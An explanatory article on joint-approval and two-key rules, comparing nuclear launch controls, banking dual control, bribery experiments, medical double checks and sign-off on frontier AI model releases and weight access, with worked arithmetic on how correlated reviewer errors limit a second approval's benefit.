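# Joint approval of high-consequence decisions: veto players, two-key rules and sign-off on frontier AI models

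## What a joint-approval rule is

A joint-approval rule allows an action only if two or more named people or bodies all agree. Organisations use such rules for decisions that seem too dangerous, or too easy to abuse, to leave to one person. Some companies require two signatures on a cheque, banks split the combination of a vault between employees, and the US Air Force requires two officers to turn their keys together to launch a missile. Political scientists study a similar arrangement in governments, and use the term "veto player" for an actor who must agree before the status quo can change.

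In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a deployment decision covers whether a developer releases an AI system, how, and under what conditions. In the simplest arrangement, the chief executive reads the safety test results and decides alone. If the chief executive misreads a test, or wants the release too badly to take a poor result seriously, a dangerous model can be released. Under a joint-approval rule, the head of safety must also agree, so a dangerous model is released only if both of them make a mistake. The drawback is that the head of safety may also block a model that was fit for release.

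Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a rule roughly like this in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. In some cases the board of directors and a separate trust must also approve the risk report.

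A keyholder is a person or body whose agreement a joint-approval rule requires. Advisers are not keyholders, however senior they are. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who can warn, audit or recommend a stop do not have control unless at least one of them can also prevent the action. By that test, the outside experts who review Anthropic's risk reports are advisers, because the company can go ahead even if they publish sharp criticism. A whole board can also be a keyholder, and it may decide its answer by majority vote.

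### The two kinds of error

A keyholder can make two kinds of error. A false approval is the approval of a proposal that deserved refusal, such as releasing a model that will help people build weapons. A false refusal is the refusal of a proposal that deserved approval, such as releasing a safe model that would have helped doctors. A keyholder's false approval rate, *a*, is the share of bad proposals they approve, and their false refusal rate, *r*, is the share of good proposals they refuse. One rate can be very low while the other is very high. For example, someone who approves everything has *r* = 0 and *a* = 1.

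Both terms describe whether the decision was right for the proposal, however carefully it was made. A diligent keyholder can still make a false approval if the test results are misleading. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an inquiry after an accident should examine how people decided with the information they had, as well as what happened afterwards. False refusals are harder to notice than false approvals. Harm often follows a false approval, and people look for the cause, but after a false refusal nobody sees what the shelved model would have done.

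Each additional keyholder might catch a bad proposal but might also block a good one. Under the two-person rule, a bad model is released only if the chief executive and the head of safety both misjudge it, while a good model is held back if either of them does. As long as everyone judges as they would have alone, adding a keyholder can never let more bad proposals through or rescue a good proposal that an existing keyholder refused. In practice, people may judge differently when they share the decision, for instance when each signer assumes that the other has read the documents.

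Joint approval reduces false approvals partly by being stricter, and a company could get that effect more easily by having the chief executive refuse whenever in doubt. A second person can add something more valuable, which is a different view of the case. For example, the head of safety may know that an unsafe model can easily pass a certain test, which the chief executive would not learn by being more cautious. If both would overlook the same flaws, the second signature mostly adds delay.

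### Unanimity, majority and other thresholds

Joint approval is the strictest member of a larger family. Under a k-of-n rule, a group of n people approves a proposal if at least k of them vote for it. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use this family to compare ways of combining fallible judgments. If k equals n, the rule is unanimity, and that is what a joint-approval rule amounts to. A majority rule sets k just above half of n. At the permissive end, where k is one, a single approval is enough. For a group of three, the options look like this:

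| Rule | Approvals needed | A bad proposal passes if | A good proposal fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval suffices | 1 of 3 | at least one person wrongly approves | all three wrongly refuse |
| Majority | 2 of 3 | at least two wrongly approve | at least two wrongly refuse |
| Unanimity | 3 of 3 | all three wrongly approve | at least one wrongly refuses |

Rules further down the table make false approvals harder and false refusals easier. No row is best for every purpose. In Li and Hai's setup, the choice of k depends on how reliable the members are, how common bad proposals are, and how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. A company that expects a wrongful release to kill people and a wrongful delay to cost a month's revenue has reason to choose a rule near the bottom of the table, while a newspaper choosing which letters to print does not.

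Relaxing a unanimity rule changes the error rates and also removes each member's veto. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a proposer who fails to persuade one member can turn to the other two. This weakens the protection against a reckless majority, but the group can still act when one member is ill or out of reach. Amazon's cloud computing service lets customers name a team of approvers for sensitive operations and set how many of them must agree.

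### Execution checks and merit reviews

Joint-approval rules differ in what approvers must judge, as well as in how many must approve. In an execution check, a second person confirms that an order is authentic and correctly carried out, without judging whether it is wise. In a merit review, the second person judges whether the action should go ahead at all. People often call both "two-person control" or "four eyes", which obscures how different they are.

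Software maintenance uses joint approval as an execution check. *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, myctrl.tools' copy of an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, prohibits changes to chosen parts of a computer system unless two qualified people approve and make them. They use their expertise to judge whether the proposed changes are "correct implementations of approved changes". Someone else has already decided that the change is a good idea. Similarly, the *two-person control* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, requires at least two authorised people to watch the material continuously, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. Missile crews also check execution when they compare the code in a launch order with a sealed code of their own, since someone else decides whether to fight.

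Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* describes a joint-approval rule used in finance. A second employee who is independent and competent must check any activity that carries a material risk, mainly to prevent mistakes in routine business and fraud by insiders. Even if two employees process a loan without mistakes or fraud, the loan may be one that the bank should not have made.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide on the merits. The risk report they review must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks, and they can find that explanation inadequate. Boards that monitor clinical trials face a comparable question when they consider whether a trial should continue.

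A single AI release may call for both kinds of check. An engineer could confirm that the file being released is the version the testers examined, that the filters against misuse are on, and that the instruction came from someone entitled to give it. Whether the company should release the model is a separate question. Problems arise when one signature has to cover both questions. If an engineer signs to confirm that the tests took place, colleagues may take the signature as a judgement that the results were acceptable, when quite possibly nobody made that judgement.

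Success at execution checks is no evidence of success at merit reviews, because the two tasks are hard in different ways. An execution check usually already has a right answer, such as whether two codes match. Trainers can rehearse the procedure, and a supervisor can plant errors to see who catches them. In a merit review, the right answer depends on how something new will behave in the world, and the keyholders may never learn whether they were right. If missile crews went fifty years without acting on a forged order, that would be good evidence that two people can authenticate an order, but no evidence that two executives can recognise a dangerous model.

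### Starting, stopping and failing to agree

Joint approval governs how an action begins. Under a proceed-by-all rule, an action starts only if every keyholder agrees. In the poll before a rocket launch, for example, the person at each control-room station answers "go" or "no-go", and one "no-go" holds the launch. Before the Artemis II flight around the moon, launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson took the final poll and received a unanimous "go", CBS News reported.

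Actions that take time also need a rule for stopping. Under a halt-by-any rule, an action under way stops as soon as any keyholder objects. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and managers may not punish anyone for pulling it. Similarly, a US regulation, in the text published by FindLaw (2025), requires offshore oil and gas operators to give all personnel the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The required safety measures listed on eCFR, the US government's website for federal regulations, also include an "ultimate work authority", and the person who holds it decides when the danger has passed and work may resume.

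An organisation can have either rule without the other. A company might require five signatures to release a model but give nobody the power to withdraw it the next day. Another might make it easy to start work and let many people stop it, which suits work where problems show up early and stopping undoes most of the harm. That arrangement is very poorly suited to publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the developer cannot recall them once strangers have downloaded them.

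Every joint-approval rule also has a default outcome, which is what happens if the keyholders do not agree or do not answer in time. NASA published the defaults for the Artemis II countdown beforehand. If the clock stopped with less than 90 seconds left, but before the automatic launch sequencer took over, the team could return to the ten-minute mark and try again if the launch window allowed. Any stop after the handover would end the attempt for that day. In IBM's *Dual authorization*, a software feature for administrators, one person's change to the settings takes effect only after a second person approves it, and a rejection restores the old settings.

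In these cases, nothing changes unless the parties agree. A company could choose the opposite default and let a release proceed unless the head of safety objects within thirty days. Silence from a busy or absent head of safety would then count as approval. False refusals would become rarer and false approvals more common, even if nobody's judgement changed.

Leaving things as they were can also be unsafe. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, another entry from the same US catalogue, advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Suppose a model already in public use begins giving out instructions for making a poison. If two executives must approve the repair and one is on a plane, waiting for the second approval does harm.

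### When a second key is real

A company can name a second keyholder without giving that person a real say in the decision. Whether they have one depends on whether they see the evidence, judge it separately, have the standing to refuse, and know what happens after a refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a person who is meant to stop something at an AI company needs information, authority, independence and time. They support this with governance theory and fifty older practices, from football referees to bank supervisors, but say that these examples are illustrations and do not prove that a practice will work for AI.

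Seeing the evidence means having enough detail and time to evaluate it. A head of safety has very little to go on if they get a two-page summary the evening before the launch, written by the team that wants the release. With the full test results and a week to read them, they might find a weak point.

Even honest approvers can easily fail to judge a decision independently. A second medical opinion, for example, is worth less if the second doctor hears how sure the first one is before looking at the case. Approvers may also collude, and the US guidance on dual authorisation suggests rotating the duty among different people to make that harder.

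A keyholder's standing depends partly on who can punish a refusal. A keyholder whose pay and promotion depend on the release has a formal right to refuse but good reasons never to do so. It also matters who can abolish the rule. An IBM administrator can switch off dual authorisation only if a second administrator approves, so one person cannot escape the requirement by removing it.

A joint-approval rule should state in advance what happens after a refusal. It might require the proposer to fix the problem and apply again, or it might let the proposer appeal to the board, or replace the keyholder and ask the successor. Anthropic's policy gives the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together, but its provisions on approval and governance include no procedure for a disagreement between them, so each has to guess whether a refusal would stand.

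Outsiders can rarely answer these questions from an organisation chart, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. They put more weight on how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop became necessary, than on the number of stops. They do not treat that number as a score because frequent stops can point to vigilant keyholders or to sloppy earlier work.

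## The nuclear two-person rule and other dual controls

The best-known joint-approval rule governs US nuclear weapons. The US Air Force keeps its Minuteman III missiles in underground silos. Crews of two officers control them from underground launch centres, and neither officer can launch a missile alone.

### How a Minuteman crew launches a missile

In public accounts, the procedure begins when a coded order reaches the launch centre. The two officers then open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one, so neither can get into the safe alone. The safe holds sealed authenticators containing verification codes, which the officers compare with the code in the order. The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate an order before they start a launch.

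Each officer then puts a launch key into a slot, and they turn the keys at the same time. The slots are too far apart for one person to turn both keys within the short time allowed, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, an online reference article. An officer who stole a colleague's key would still need someone else to turn one of the keys.

Two officers could still agree to do something forbidden, or both accept a false order. Other launch centres reduce that risk. Normally, a crew in a second centre must also verify the order and turn its keys, so a launch takes four people. The Air Force's safety rules require at least two centres in a squadron to monitor each missile site and to be able to block a launch command. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must begin blocking it immediately.

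### What the rule protects against

The two-person rule applies to much more than launches. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction the service has since replaced, also covered maintenance, security and transport. Its stated aim was to prevent anyone acting alone from carrying out "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. That wording includes honest mistakes as well as sabotage.

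Under the nuclear two-person rule, each member of a team had to be certified under a programme that screens people for reliability, know the safety requirements for the task, and be able to detect a wrong step promptly. A guard who did not understand a technician's work would not have counted as the second person. Two people with only interim certification could not form a team.

The instruction also required staff to report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person did nothing. The Air Force could therefore find weak spots without waiting for an accident. Lapses in a merit review are much harder to detect this way, because two executives can sit in the same room, read the same documents and still not think seriously about the decision.

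Even for checks on execution, the two-person rule works only if people carry out the checks. In 2007, a US bomber flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country after several crews had failed to check them. The rule also assumes that at least one member of the team is honest. The United States guards against a whole team going wrong partly by withholding codes from it. A permissive action link is a device that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these devices for US nuclear weapons in NATO countries in 1962, partly because foreign troops or a rogue unit might seize the weapons. The Minuteman safety rules similarly bar any individual, and any team that transports or installs codes, from having all the information needed to launch a weapon.

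### The president decides alone

All of these measures are execution checks, and a crew that receives a genuine order is supposed to launch. In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The president may consult the defence secretary or military commanders, but does not need their agreement or that of Congress. The officers who transmit the order confirm the president's identity, but no step tests the president's judgement or sanity.

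A serious argument for this arrangement is that the president may not have time to consult a second person. A missile launched from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, and the president might have only a few minutes to respond before it destroyed American missiles on the ground. If a second keyholder were out of reach, the country might be unable to retaliate, and an enemy who knew this might be more willing to attack. The argument is much weaker for a first strike, because there would usually be time to ask someone else. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war, which would add a review of the merits by a second body.

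Major Harold Hering raised this gap in late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president. Hering had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and was training as a Minuteman launch officer. During a class, he asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training. Hering got no answer that satisfied him and asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership".

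Hering appealed. At the hearing, the Air Force argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being and his oath required him to do what was right for the country. The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975. General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had attached his own conditions to turning the key, while Hering insisted that he had always been prepared to follow orders and had only wanted to hear what checks existed higher up.

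The Air Force had a point that launch crews are the wrong people to make such a check. A launch officer sees a code and knows almost nothing about the crisis behind it, so asking every crew to judge the merits of an order would lead to many wrongful refusals and probably add little good judgement. But this justifies a crew's obedience only if someone better informed has reviewed the decision. Hering assumed that someone had, and asked who it was.

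### A second key at the level of decision

On paper, India gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to a group rather than one person. In January 2003, its government announced that only a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise their use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser provides advice and carries out the Political Council's orders. However, the announcement did not include a rule for disagreements among the Political Council's members. If all of them must consent, each can block the use of nuclear weapons. If the prime minister can overrule the others, they are only advisers, which would make India's arrangement closer to the American one than it appears.

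The Thor missiles in Britain are a clearer case. The United States supplied 60 of them, which stood at bases in eastern England between 1959 and 1963. British crews operated the missiles, while the Americans kept custody of the warheads. A 1958 agreement required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch. A British officer held the key for launching the missile, and an American officer held the key for arming its warhead. Canada accepted a dual-key arrangement for US warheads on its Bomarc air-defence missiles in 1963. The UN and NATO later used the term "dual key" for their joint control of air strikes in Bosnia.

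Like a Minuteman crew, the two officers at a Thor base each needed a valid order before turning a key, but their orders came from separate governments. The prime minister and the president could each judge whether a launch was wise, and if either refused, the missile would stay where it was or fly without a live warhead. Britain gained protection against an American decision to start a war from British soil, but accepted that its Thors might be useless in an emergency. They stood above ground, and two leaders on different continents would have had to agree before Soviet missiles arrived.

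### Submarine B-59

Writers on nuclear risk often cite Vasily Arkhipov as the example of a keyholder who refused. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The submarine was hot and short of air, and its officers had lost contact with Moscow. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before the torpedo could be fired, and Captain Valentin Savitsky and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, were in favour, but Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be on board, refused.

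Historians disagree about how much of this happened. The story relies heavily on the memories of Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on the submarine. Orlov recalled that Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and Maslennikov and decided to surface. In that account, the officers advised the captain but did not vote. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave such an order at all. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the greatest danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when US aircraft flew low over it, firing and shining searchlights, and the captain could have taken this for an attack.

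It is also unclear what the rule was. Accounts differ on the orders the captains received before they sailed, and therefore on whether firing required permission from Moscow, the agreement of certain officers on board, or both. If Arkhipov had a formal veto, B-59 is a striking example of someone using it on the merits under extreme pressure. Otherwise, the incident is better evidence for the value of having a calm and respected colleague present. His presence was partly luck in either case, and we can't infer from a single disputed incident how reliably a third keyholder would prevent a mistake.

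### Vaults, payments and collusion

Banks also use dual control. They split a vault's combination between employees to make it harder for one person to steal, and they require a second approval for large transfers, which also catches mistakes such as an extra zero in the amount.

A related method, separation of duties, divides a transaction into steps and gives them to different people. For example, one employee adds a supplier to the payment system, another approves the invoice, and a third compares the payments with the bank statement. This prevents an employee who invents a supplier from also paying it and hiding the payment. The Air Force's 2013 instruction applied the same idea to the tamper seals used on nuclear equipment: the people who stored and accounted for the seals could not be the ones who installed them.

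Both methods have a well-known weakness to collusion. If the two employees who each hold half of the vault combination decide to rob the bank together, splitting the combination doesn't stop them. It probably still helps, because a thief has to find a willing partner, share the money, and risk approaching someone who reports the plan. Anti-corruption advisers often recommend the four-eyes principle for public officials for the same reason, since bribing two people should be harder than bribing one.

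### Bribery experiments with two officials

Several economists have tested this in the laboratory. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 participants in Munich play a bribery game for real money. Some played clients and others played officials, and the instructions did not mention corruption. In each of ten rounds, the client could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the payment could spend 4 units to do the client a favour worth 16. The favour cost the public 24 units, which came out of other participants' earnings or, in some sessions, a donation to Doctors without Borders.

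Some clients dealt with one official and others with a pair. The officials in a pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they did not agree after that, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

With one official, 25% of possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two officials, 47% succeeded when each received the full tripled payment, and 42% when they had to split it, which is closer to what happens in a real office. If two officials had each independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, both would have agreed to only about 6% of them.

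The main reason seems to be how the officials resolved disagreements. When each received the full payment, they disagreed at first in 32% of cases, and the official who favoured the corrupt deal won over the other in 73% of those. When they split the payment, the figures were 39% and 53%. In both conditions, the honest official could have blocked the deal by holding firm. Schikora also found that only about 12% of the 132 statements in the messages mentioned the harm to others, while 56% argued for a strategy to get more money out of the client over time. Pairs were better at this than individuals because they tended to turn down small payments and reward large ones, which taught clients to pay more.

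The same figures suggest that discussion weakened the veto. If the officials' first, separate choices had been final, corrupt deals would have succeeded in 24% and 22% of cases in the two versions, about the rate for a single official. The comparison is rough, because people might have chosen differently had they known there would be no second round. But it gives some reason to have keyholders record their own judgement before they talk to each other.

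Some features of the experiment also favoured collusion. The same people stayed together for ten rounds, both officials profited from the deal, and nobody could catch or punish them, whereas a bank clerk who colludes risks prison. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a second signature nearly doubles corruption in real offices. The finding more likely to apply elsewhere is that a veto does little when both keyholders gain from approving. Two executives who hold shares in the same AI company may be in a similar position when they consider a profitable release.

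Another experiment gave broadly the same result. Bühren, Li and colleagues (*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, 2015) compared individuals with groups in China and Germany. They found that groups were more corrupt in both countries, whether paying or taking bribes, although German women were less corrupt in groups. The participants were 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai (Li, Bühren and Frank, *Converted data*, 2015). Results from students may not carry over to experienced officials, and the differences by sex and country suggest that the effect depends a good deal on who is in the group.

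Other experiments found that adding a person can reduce bribery. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This reduced bribes when people played repeatedly but made no difference when they played once. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor who could report and penalise bribery, in an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially because people expected the monitor to expose them. The monitor's task was to expose the deal, whereas Schikora's second official had a share in it and could only refuse to take part.

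In *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, Lambsdorff (2015) attributes the weakness of the four-eyes principle partly to social causes. Two people who work together develop sympathy for each other, and one overlooks the other's offence and then becomes part of it. Each can also excuse a corrupt act on the grounds that the other did not object. Lambsdorff concludes that the principle does not help to reduce corruption, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. He relies on the experiments in Munich and in China and Germany, which predate the mixed results of Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch. He still accepts two-person rules for nuclear weapons, bank vaults and large transfers, where the aim is to prevent one person from making a disastrous error.

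### Access to AI model weights

AI companies have borrowed two-person control to protect their models from theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, proposed five levels of security for weights, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. Level 3 is the first to include approval by more than one person for sensitive access, and the first meant to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees. RAND warned that insiders are among the biggest risks for a company that has only reached level 2.

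A second approval is one of many measures in that proposal. Level 3 also requires a company to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and to make those who remain work through software that makes copying difficult. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to cut access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth it. The collusion problem supports the first view, because fewer people with access means fewer possible pairs of thieves.

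In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. The company's accompanying report described the measures as protection against non-state attackers. Its security standard at the time covered basic insider risk, but not sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic was therefore not promising to stop two employees working together for a foreign intelligence service.

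Anthropic had also begun to limit how quickly data could leave the computing environment that holds the weights. RAND estimates that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so stealing a copy over a slow connection would take a long time and give the company more chance to notice. This limit could help even if both approvers were dishonest, provided that they could not switch it off.

An employee who approves a colleague's request for access to model weights is performing an execution check. They can ask whether the colleague is entitled to the weights and needs them for an assigned task. Someone else decides whether the company should have trained the model or should release it.

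Two-party access also works only for things that a company can lock up. A later RAND report considers algorithmic insights, the ideas and methods that make a model work well. Companies can keep weights on a few secured servers, but these insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a screen a visitor can see. A company can make such leaks less likely, but it cannot require a second person's approval each time an employee talks about work.

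## How much error a second approval removes

A second approval helps most when the two keyholders rarely make the same mistake. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the benefit, and researchers have measured how often two programmers, nurses, radiologists or language models make the same mistake.

### Two keyholders who err independently

Suppose each keyholder approves 10% of bad proposals and refuses 10% of good ones, so *a* = *r* = 0.1. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one keyholder's mistake makes the other's no more or less likely. Both then approve a bad proposal with probability *a*², or 1%. A good proposal gets both approvals with probability (1 − *r*)², or 81%, so false refusals rise from 10% to 19%.

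These percentages can mislead if most proposals are good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are bad. One keyholder approves 5 of the bad ones and refuses 95 of the good ones. Two keyholders approve an average of 0.5 bad ones and refuse about 180 good ones. Requiring a second signature therefore blocks 19 additional good proposals for every additional bad one it stops. For a third signature, the figure rises to 171, because few bad proposals are left to catch.

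In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz used this kind of reasoning to compare hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one member can accept it. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) added committees with any voting threshold. A two-level hierarchy and a committee of two that must be unanimous both accept a project only if both members approve it, but the hierarchy needs fewer reviews because the upper level never sees what the lower level refused. In the example above, the second keyholder would review 860 proposals instead of 1,000.

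Sah and Stiglitz assume that members pass on only a yes or a no, and that a member's error rates stay much the same however the organisation is structured. They also treat members' errors as independent in their formulas. A keyholder who reasons about how the others will vote may behave differently from what Sah and Stiglitz assume.

### When errors overlap

The correlation of errors, ρ, measures how far two keyholders tend to be wrong about the same proposals. If both have the false approval rate *a*, the probability that both approve a bad proposal is

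*a*² + ρ*a*(1 − *a*).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap, which is zero when ρ is 0 and brings the total up to *a* when ρ is 1. In the same way, the false refusal rate for the pair is 2*r* − *r*² − ρ*r*(1 − *r*). With *a* = *r* = 0.1, the results are:

| ρ | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that fail | Chance that the second keyholder repeats a false approval |
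|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

At ρ = 0.5, the second keyholder removes a little under half of the false approvals instead of nine-tenths. At ρ = 1, the second keyholder always agrees with the first and changes nothing.

Engineers call it a "common-cause failure" when one cause disables several parts that were meant to back each other up. Adding more parts of the same kind does little to prevent it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bad proposals have a flaw that the company's tests cannot detect, so every keyholder approves them. Each keyholder also wrongly approves 50 of the other 950, independently of the others. One keyholder then lets through 100 bad proposals, two let through about 53, and three let through just over 50. Adding more keyholders cannot bring the number below 50,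 but a better test could.

### When a second key pays

Whether the exchange is worth making depends on what the errors cost. Let *b* be the share of proposals that are bad, *L* the loss from approving a bad one, and *V* the value of approving a good one. By the formulas above, a second keyholder cuts the false approval rate by (1 − ρ)*a*(1 − *a*) and raises the false refusal rate by (1 − ρ)*r*(1 − *r*). If ρ is the same for both kinds of error, the average gain per proposal is

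(1 − ρ)[*b*·*a*(1 − *a*)·*L* − (1 − *b*)·*r*(1 − *r*)·*V*].

With *b* = 0.05 and *a* = *r* = 0.1, the gain is zero when *L* = 19*V*. If the loss from a bad approval is more than 19 times the value of a good one, the second key produces a net gain, before counting the cost of the review. At exactly 19 times, a company that approved everything unread would also break even, because the value of 95 good proposals would equal the loss from 5 bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz call such a set of proposals neutral in quality. If only one proposal in 1,000 were bad, the loss would have to exceed 999*V* to justify the second key. Few ordinary products could cause a loss that large relative to their value, but an AI model that could help someone start an epidemic might.

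Correlation between the keyholders' errors shrinks any gain from a second approval but does not move the break-even point. Suppose *L* is 100*V*. The second keyholder is then worth about 0.36*V* per proposal if errors are independent, 0.18*V* at ρ = 0.5 and 0.04*V* at ρ = 0.9. If the extra review costs 0.1*V* in salaries and delay, it is worthwhile at ρ = 0.5 but not at ρ = 0.9. Below the break-even point, a second keyholder does harm. A rubber stamp then does less harm than an independent reviewer because it refuses fewer good proposals.

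The figure of 19 also depends on the two error rates being equal. For lenient keyholders with *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.05, the break-even loss falls to about 4*V*. For strict ones with *a* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.3, it rises to about 204*V*, because the first reviewer already stops nearly all the bad proposals and the second rejects many of the good ones that remain.

The two kinds of error may also have different correlations. A bad proposal that reaches a keyholder may look good to almost everyone, while people refuse good proposals for various personal reasons. If ρ is 0.8 for false approvals and 0.2 for false refusals, the break-even loss in the original example rises from 19*V* to 76*V*.

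### Programs written separately

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method should be extremely reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

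Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

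Of the programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them.

Another pair of programs, again one from each university, failed together 325 times, where chance would have produced about 2 joint failures. The correlation between them is only about 0.22. When each party is rarely wrong, *a*² is tiny, so even a modest ρ accounts for nearly all of the joint errors. Careful keyholders can therefore make many more joint errors than they would if their errors were independent, even when the correlation between them is low.

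Many of the shared mistakes involved geometry. Four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second explanation matters for joint approval because a proposal that reaches final sign-off has usually survived earlier checks, so any remaining flaw may be of a kind that people tend to miss.

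The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded that anyone who assumes errors are independent may overestimate the method's reliability, but they did not claim that the method never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

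### Nurses who check each other's doses

In many hospitals, a second nurse checks a drug before the patient gets it. This is an execution check, because the nurses compare the drug and dose with an order someone else wrote. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double checking reduces errors. It rated only three studies as good, and one of those measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Of the other two, an observational study in Finland found much lower odds of an error after a double check. A simulation with 43 pairs of nurses had a result in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive.

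Few of the studies recorded whether the second nurse checked independently. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, such as the drug or the dose, and the second may then see what they expect.

Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, but only 36 received one. Another 3,296 received a primed check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Counting departures from hospital procedure as errors, the error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. The checks took the second nurse more than six minutes on average, and the researchers estimated that they cost the hospital about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

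When the check was optional, nurses who asked for one made 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for those who did not. Those who asked may have done so when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. The study included too few independent checks to show whether independence would have helped.

A randomised trial has since tested that directly. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) describes simulations with planted errors, in which 82 nurses prepared drugs. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If paired nurses had missed errors independently and at the same rate as when working alone, the pairs would have caught about 89%. The shortfall corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5.

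That estimate is rough, because some nurses checked less carefully when they knew a colleague would check too. Nurses with less than five years' experience gained nothing from the second check, while more experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5%.

ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* defends the practice, arguing that someone who prepares a drug and checks it alone is likely to overlook their own error. The trial gives some support to that position, at least for experienced nurses, but none to a rule that counts any two signatures as a double check.

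### Two readers for each mammogram

In much of Europe, two readers examine every mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. If clearing a woman counts as an approval, a missed cancer is a false approval and an unnecessary recall for further tests is a false refusal. Many programmes send disagreements to a third reader or a group, so one reader's objection doesn't automatically lead to a recall.

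*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied the records of 1.1 million women in England. For about a third of them, the computer system hid the first reader's decision from the second reader. The first readers detected 3,066 cancers among these women. The second reading and the handling of disagreements raised the total to 3,355, an increase of about 9%.

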